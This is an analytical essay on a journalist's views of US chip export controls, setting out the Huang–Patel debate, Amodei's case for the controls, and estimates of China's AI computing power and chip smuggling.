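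Some of Nvidia's growth outside China may also come from Chinese demand. When a Chinese company rents chips in Malaysia, Nvidia's customer is the data centre's owner, so the sale may not appear as Chinese revenue. Nvidia's business with national and regional AI projects, most of it through neoclouds, more than tripled in the year to July 2026. Kress named a Malaysian company among those customers, but no published figure shows how much of the demand was Chinese. The November rule may give some indication. Nvidia's forecast of $130 billion for the quarter to January 2027 is 12% higher than the previous quarter's figure, but the quarter has an extra week, as TechPowerUp's *NVIDIA Reports Q3 2026 Earnings of $115.8 Billion* (2026) shows. Per week, the forecast rise is about 4%, after a 20% rise the quarter before.

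## Does Kim think the controls help or harm US leadership in AI?

Kim has not said in any article or interview found so far whether the controls are good for the United States. In his April 2025 article, he assessed how one restriction would affect Nvidia's earnings but did not evaluate the policy. He came closest to the wider question in April 2026, when he criticised on X an interviewer who had pressed Huang about selling chips to China. The remark puts him closer to Huang than to the interviewer, but it was a jibe about one interview and one analogy, and he could have made it whether he supported or opposed the controls.

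### Kim's remark about the Patel interview

The interviewer was the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel (not Dylan Patel of SemiAnalysis), who argued with Huang about China for nearly 40 minutes. Patel's main example was Mythos Preview, a model just announced by Anthropic, the maker of the AI model Claude. Anthropic was keeping it from the public because it had found thousands of serious security flaws in widely used software. Patel asked whether it would threaten American security if Chinese companies had the chips to train such a model and run millions of copies of it.

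According to a news aggregator's copy of the exchange on X, Kim wrote that Patel was too taken with Anthropic's point of view and mocked the comparison of AI to uranium. Patel replied that he plays devil's advocate with every guest and had also pressed Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei.

The interview transcript supports Patel's reply. He introduced the subject by saying that he didn't know whether selling chips to China was good. He also recalled asking Amodei, who supports the controls, why America and China couldn't both have a "country of geniuses in the datacenter". Kim's impression is understandable, though, because Patel relied on Anthropic's model and quoted Amodei. The economist Noah Smith notes in his newsletter, Noahpinion, that Patel rarely debates his guests but did so here. Patel may have had good reason to. *Notes on Jensen v Dwarkesh*, from the China and technology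 newsletter ChinaTalk, complains that Huang's earlier interviewers, including a former deputy defence secretary who now runs CSIS, had hardly raised the subject.

Patel himself made the uranium comparison, arguing that the United States has more nuclear weapons than anyone else and still doesn't send enriched uranium abroad, so being ahead is no reason to supply a rival. Huang called this "a lousy analogy", because China can make chips itself and because the same logic would apply to memory chips or electricity. In fact the United States does export low-enriched uranium for power reactors under licence, which is rather like letting China buy chips below a performance limit. Huang's objection works only if China can make enough good chips.

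Kim may have disliked the alarm more than the policy. On the *About* page of his newsletter, Key Context, he promises not to spread "fearmongering sensationalism", and he recommends Patel's newsletter to his readers. He also covered the interview there, in a post called "Newswrap: TSMC Earnings, Nvidia I'm 'No Loser' CEO on Dwarkesh Podcast". The title plays on Huang's retort that Patel was not talking to "somebody who woke up a loser", and could be admiring or teasing.

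On 12 November 2026, the day Huang resigned, Kim (2026) wrote in *Jensen Huang Resigns. Who Should Replace Him to Keep Nvidia Successful?* that the scandal might bring more restrictions, including an end to the "loophole" for remote Chinese customers. The Commerce Department announced its November rule four days later. Wright (2026) reported in *Trump Admin Moves to Strangle China's Remote Access to American AI Chips* that the department wanted to make it harder for companies based in "countries of concern" to train advanced models on American chips.

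As in 2025, Kim wrote about what this would mean for Nvidia. He expected robust revenue growth the next year even if analysts had to cut their growth estimates sharply, and he called the shares "extremely undervalued" at $160. His use of the word "loophole" is weak evidence that he wanted the rule, because the press was already using it.

### Huang's case for selling

Huang's argument depends on software as much as chips. Developers program Nvidia's chips through its CUDA platform, and moving a program to another company's chips takes time and money. By his count, half of the world's AI developers are in China, and they publish more open models, which anyone may download and run, than developers anywhere else. The models they develop on Nvidia chips run best on Nvidia chips, wherever people use them. Huang told Patel that if these developers switch to Huawei, countries in the Middle East,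 Africa and Southeast Asia that adopt Chinese models will have a reason to buy Huawei's hardware too. He blames similar policies for the decline of the American telecommunications equipment industry.

He adds that the controls can't stop Chinese AI. China has plenty of electricity and can link larger numbers of weaker chips. Huawei has just had a record year, and several Chinese chip companies have gone public. Huang agrees that the United States should have the newest chips first and in the greatest numbers, and he isn't asking to sell China everything.

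Many people who don't work for Nvidia agree with Huang and Rhodium Group that the controls sped up China's drive to make its own chips. CSIS's *Export Controls* takes this view, as does Kumar (2025), a professor of computer engineering, in *China does not need Nvidia chips in the AI war*. Mueller, in *Jensen Huang saga hides America's big chip blunder*, points to a $47 billion Chinese state fund for semiconductors, launched in May 2024. But the drive began before 2022, so the controls can be blamed only for speeding it up. Semafor's Reed Albergotti calls China's technological independence "inevitable" and thinks the controls have undoubtedly helped American AI.

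The claim that sales would keep China dependent is harder to establish. Patel pointed out that Tesla and Apple sold excellent products in China for years, and Chinese companies still built strong rivals to both. He also noted that Anthropic runs its models on Amazon's and Google's chips as well as Nvidia's. Huang answered that computing platforms are much harder to switch than cars.

The debate inside China gives Huang some support. *Acceleration or Autonomy?*, by Wang and Delach, describes Chinese commentators weighing the faster progress that H200s would bring against the country's independence. The two conflict only if buying Nvidia's chips would hold back the domestic industry, as Huang believes. But that risk also gives Beijing a reason to refuse the chips, which makes his policy difficult to carry out.

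### Amodei's case for the controls

Amodei and others who support the controls argue that computing is China's main constraint, since it has excellent researchers and ample electricity, and that chips sold there narrow the American lead. Patel put the argument to Huang that every additional chip helps, however many China already has, because a developer with more computing can train a better model and run more copies of it.

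On this view, even a lead of a few months is valuable. Because Anthropic reached Mythos's abilities first, it could give American companies time to fix their software before anyone released a similar model. The number of chips still matters after training because it limits how many copies of a model can run, and a million copies of an AI hacker are more dangerous than a thousand. Amodei has said that celebrating chip sales to China for spreading American technology is like Boeing boasting that it made the casings for nuclear missiles sold to North Korea. Huang called the comparison "lunacy".

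Huang first answered that Anthropic had trained Mythos on a fairly ordinary amount of computing, which China already has in abundance. Patel then asked how Nvidia's chips could be good enough to beat Huawei's in China yet make no difference to what China could do. Huang replied that buyers with no better choice take what is available. That explains why Huawei sells more when Nvidia is absent, but not why Nvidia's better chips would leave Chinese AI no stronger. Pressed further, he conceded the point: "of course we're going to send them compute. So what?" He thinks the gain to American technology is worth it. The two sides agree that sales would help Chinese AI developers, but disagree about how much that matters compared with the risk of building up Huawei.

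Both men have a commercial interest in their answers. Nvidia wants to sell chips to China, and Anthropic competes with Chinese AI companies. The introduction to Mueller's article accuses leading AI labs of wanting protection from competition.

### How short of computing power is China?

When Patel asked how many chips Huawei had shipped, Huang said "millions". Outside estimates are lower. According to *Regulations and implications of selling NVIDIA's H200 chips to China*, the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, averaged several forecasts and put Huawei's 2026 output at the equivalent of 390,000 H200s. Patel put Huawei's 910C at between a third and a half of an H200. At that rate, 390,000 H200s equal about 780,000 to 1.2 million 910Cs, so Huang's figure is closer to the forecasts as a count of chips than as a measure of computing power.

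*Assessing Outcomes of H200 Exports to China*, from another think tank, IAPS, estimates how many chips the January 2026 rule would let American companies sell to China. The rule caps exports at half of US sales, so the estimate also implies how many the US bought.

| | H200s or similar chips |
|---|---|
| Huawei's expected output in 2026 | 390,000 |
| US purchases of the H200 and AMD's MI325X in 2025 | about 1.8 million |
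| Maximum exports to China under the January 2026 rule | about 890,000 |
| H200s that Nvidia delivered to China by July 2026 | at most about 33,000 |

Huawei's whole output for 2026 would therefore equal little more than a fifth of American buyers' 2025 purchases of two chips that were no longer the newest. Exports up to the cap would have more than tripled the computing power China gained that year. IAPS concludes that such exports would seriously strengthen Chinese AI and that the United States could not keep the chips from military users. Actual deliveries were too small to properly test Huang's hopes for the sales or his opponents' fears.

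Huawei is also behind on quality. It doesn't plan to release a chip close to the H200 until the end of 2027. Export controls on manufacturing equipment have kept Chinese factories from buying the most advanced lithography machines, so they rely on an older process. In ChinaTalk's *AI Hardware Net Assessment*, Chris McGuire, who worked on technology at the National Security Council under Biden, disputes Huang's remark that China is "nanoseconds behind" in chipmaking. In the Patel interview, Huang called China's computing capacity enormous, which is hard to reconcile with his claim that the United States has 100 times more than anywhere else. Patel had cited estimates that the United States can produce only about ten times as much computing power as China.

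Patel cited the founder of China's DeepSeek and the leaders of Qwen, Alibaba's AI team, as saying that a lack of computing power holds them back. Zhang Yuchun, a manager at the Chinese cloud company SuperCloud, told Reuters that training the leading Chinese models "still relies on Nvidia cards", as Tom's Hardware reported. These statements are weaker evidence than they seem, because American labs also complain that they are short of computing power.

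Chinese companies' efforts to get Nvidia chips are better evidence. In *What’s going on with Jensen Huang, Megaspeed, and export controls?*, Grunewald (2026) estimates that smuggled chips and chips rented abroad probably make up almost half of China's AI computing. He describes how Megaspeed, a Singapore-based company, bought at least $4.6 billion of Nvidia servers to rent to Alibaba and other Chinese firms. 24/7 Wall St.'s *Moonshot's Bid to Rent 8,000+ Nvidia Blackwell GPUs via Europe* (2026) cites a CNBC report that the Chinese lab Moonshot held talks about renting Blackwell chips in Europe, mainly for inference.

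Nanos, Patel and Sherman (2026), in *No Red Flags*, calculate that restricted Nvidia chips drawing more than 1.5 gigawatts ended up in China. At one to two kilowatts per chip, including its share of the surrounding equipment, that is roughly 750,000 to 1.5 million chips. The flow of these chips into China shows that the controls are much weaker in practice than on paper. It supports Huang's claim that China already has plenty of computing power, but weakens his claim that China can manage with its own chips, since so much of that computing power comes from Nvidia.

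Huang also argued that clever algorithms matter more than hardware, citing DeepSeek as an example. This is hard to reconcile with Kim's argument that DeepSeek's efficient models would not lead to a glut of computing. If efficient developers still want more chips, efficiency doesn't remove China's shortage, and Amodei's argument still holds. But Kim was writing about demand for Nvidia's products and hasn't applied the point to China.

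### What Kim's argument about Nvidia implies for the policy

Critics of the controls often complain that they deprive American companies of revenue they need to stay ahead. Huang told CNBC in May 2025 that missing the Chinese market would be "a tremendous loss" and that access to it would create American jobs, Fortune (2025) reported. Kim wrote in April 2025 that Nvidia could lose China without lasting harm. If he was right, the complaint is much weaker, at least for Nvidia, though Kim has not drawn this conclusion himself.

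Nvidia's accounts support the same conclusion. Excluding the H20 charge, its operating profit in early 2025 was nearly eight times its running costs, including research, so it did not need Chinese customers to pay for its next chips. By October 2025, Huang was saying that all of Nvidia's forecasts excluded China and that any sales there would be "a bonus", according to Ma (2025).

Losing sales to China still costs Nvidia significant revenue. CSIS argues that making H200s for China would not take supplies from Nvidia's newest chips, because their supply chains are separate. If so, Nvidia can't replace every lost H200 sale with a sale of something else. Kim's reasoning also doesn't apply to companies that depend more on China or have fewer buyers waiting elsewhere.

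None of this affects Huang's argument about dependence. Nvidia could break sales records every quarter while Chinese developers moved to Huawei, and the United States could lose influence over how the world builds AI years before Nvidia's shareholders noticed. Someone can therefore accept everything in Kim's article and still oppose the controls for Huang's reasons. Readers who agree with Amodei can conclude from the article that the controls cost Nvidia less than the company has suggested.

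### How independent is Kim of Nvidia?

Kim avoids individual US technology stocks, and he says he also holds no single-company funds or stakes in private technology start-ups. He may own diversified funds that include technology shares, and a fund that tracks the US market will hold a lot of Nvidia stock. He pays his own way to Nvidia's GTC conference and to Computex, a trade show in Taiwan. These sensible rules remove the most obvious conflicts of interest.

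Kim's access to industry executives is harder to rule out as an influence. He has interviewed Huang and wrote a history of Nvidia. Of the 13 interviewees he lists by name, ten run or have run companies that make, design or rent out AI hardware or supply those that do. None of the 13 is a security official or a specialist in export controls. A reporter with those contacts will hear the industry's complaints about the controls more often than the government's reasons for them. Kim also has a reputation to protect, because he named Nvidia as one of his three best AI hardware stocks in December 2023.

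But Kim is willing to criticize Huang. In his book he compared Nvidia to a Formula 1 car built around Huang, according to Stratechery's *An Interview with Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang About Chip Controls, AI Factories*. When Huang resigned, Kim wrote that he had changed his mind and that the company could thrive under someone else. He still ranked Huang among the greatest chief executives ever, but called his conduct "an incredible display of hubris and carelessness".

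The April 2025 article was also awkward for Nvidia. Shareholders could welcome its prediction that the company would be fine, but Nvidia's lobbyists were trying to persuade Washington that the restrictions did serious damage.
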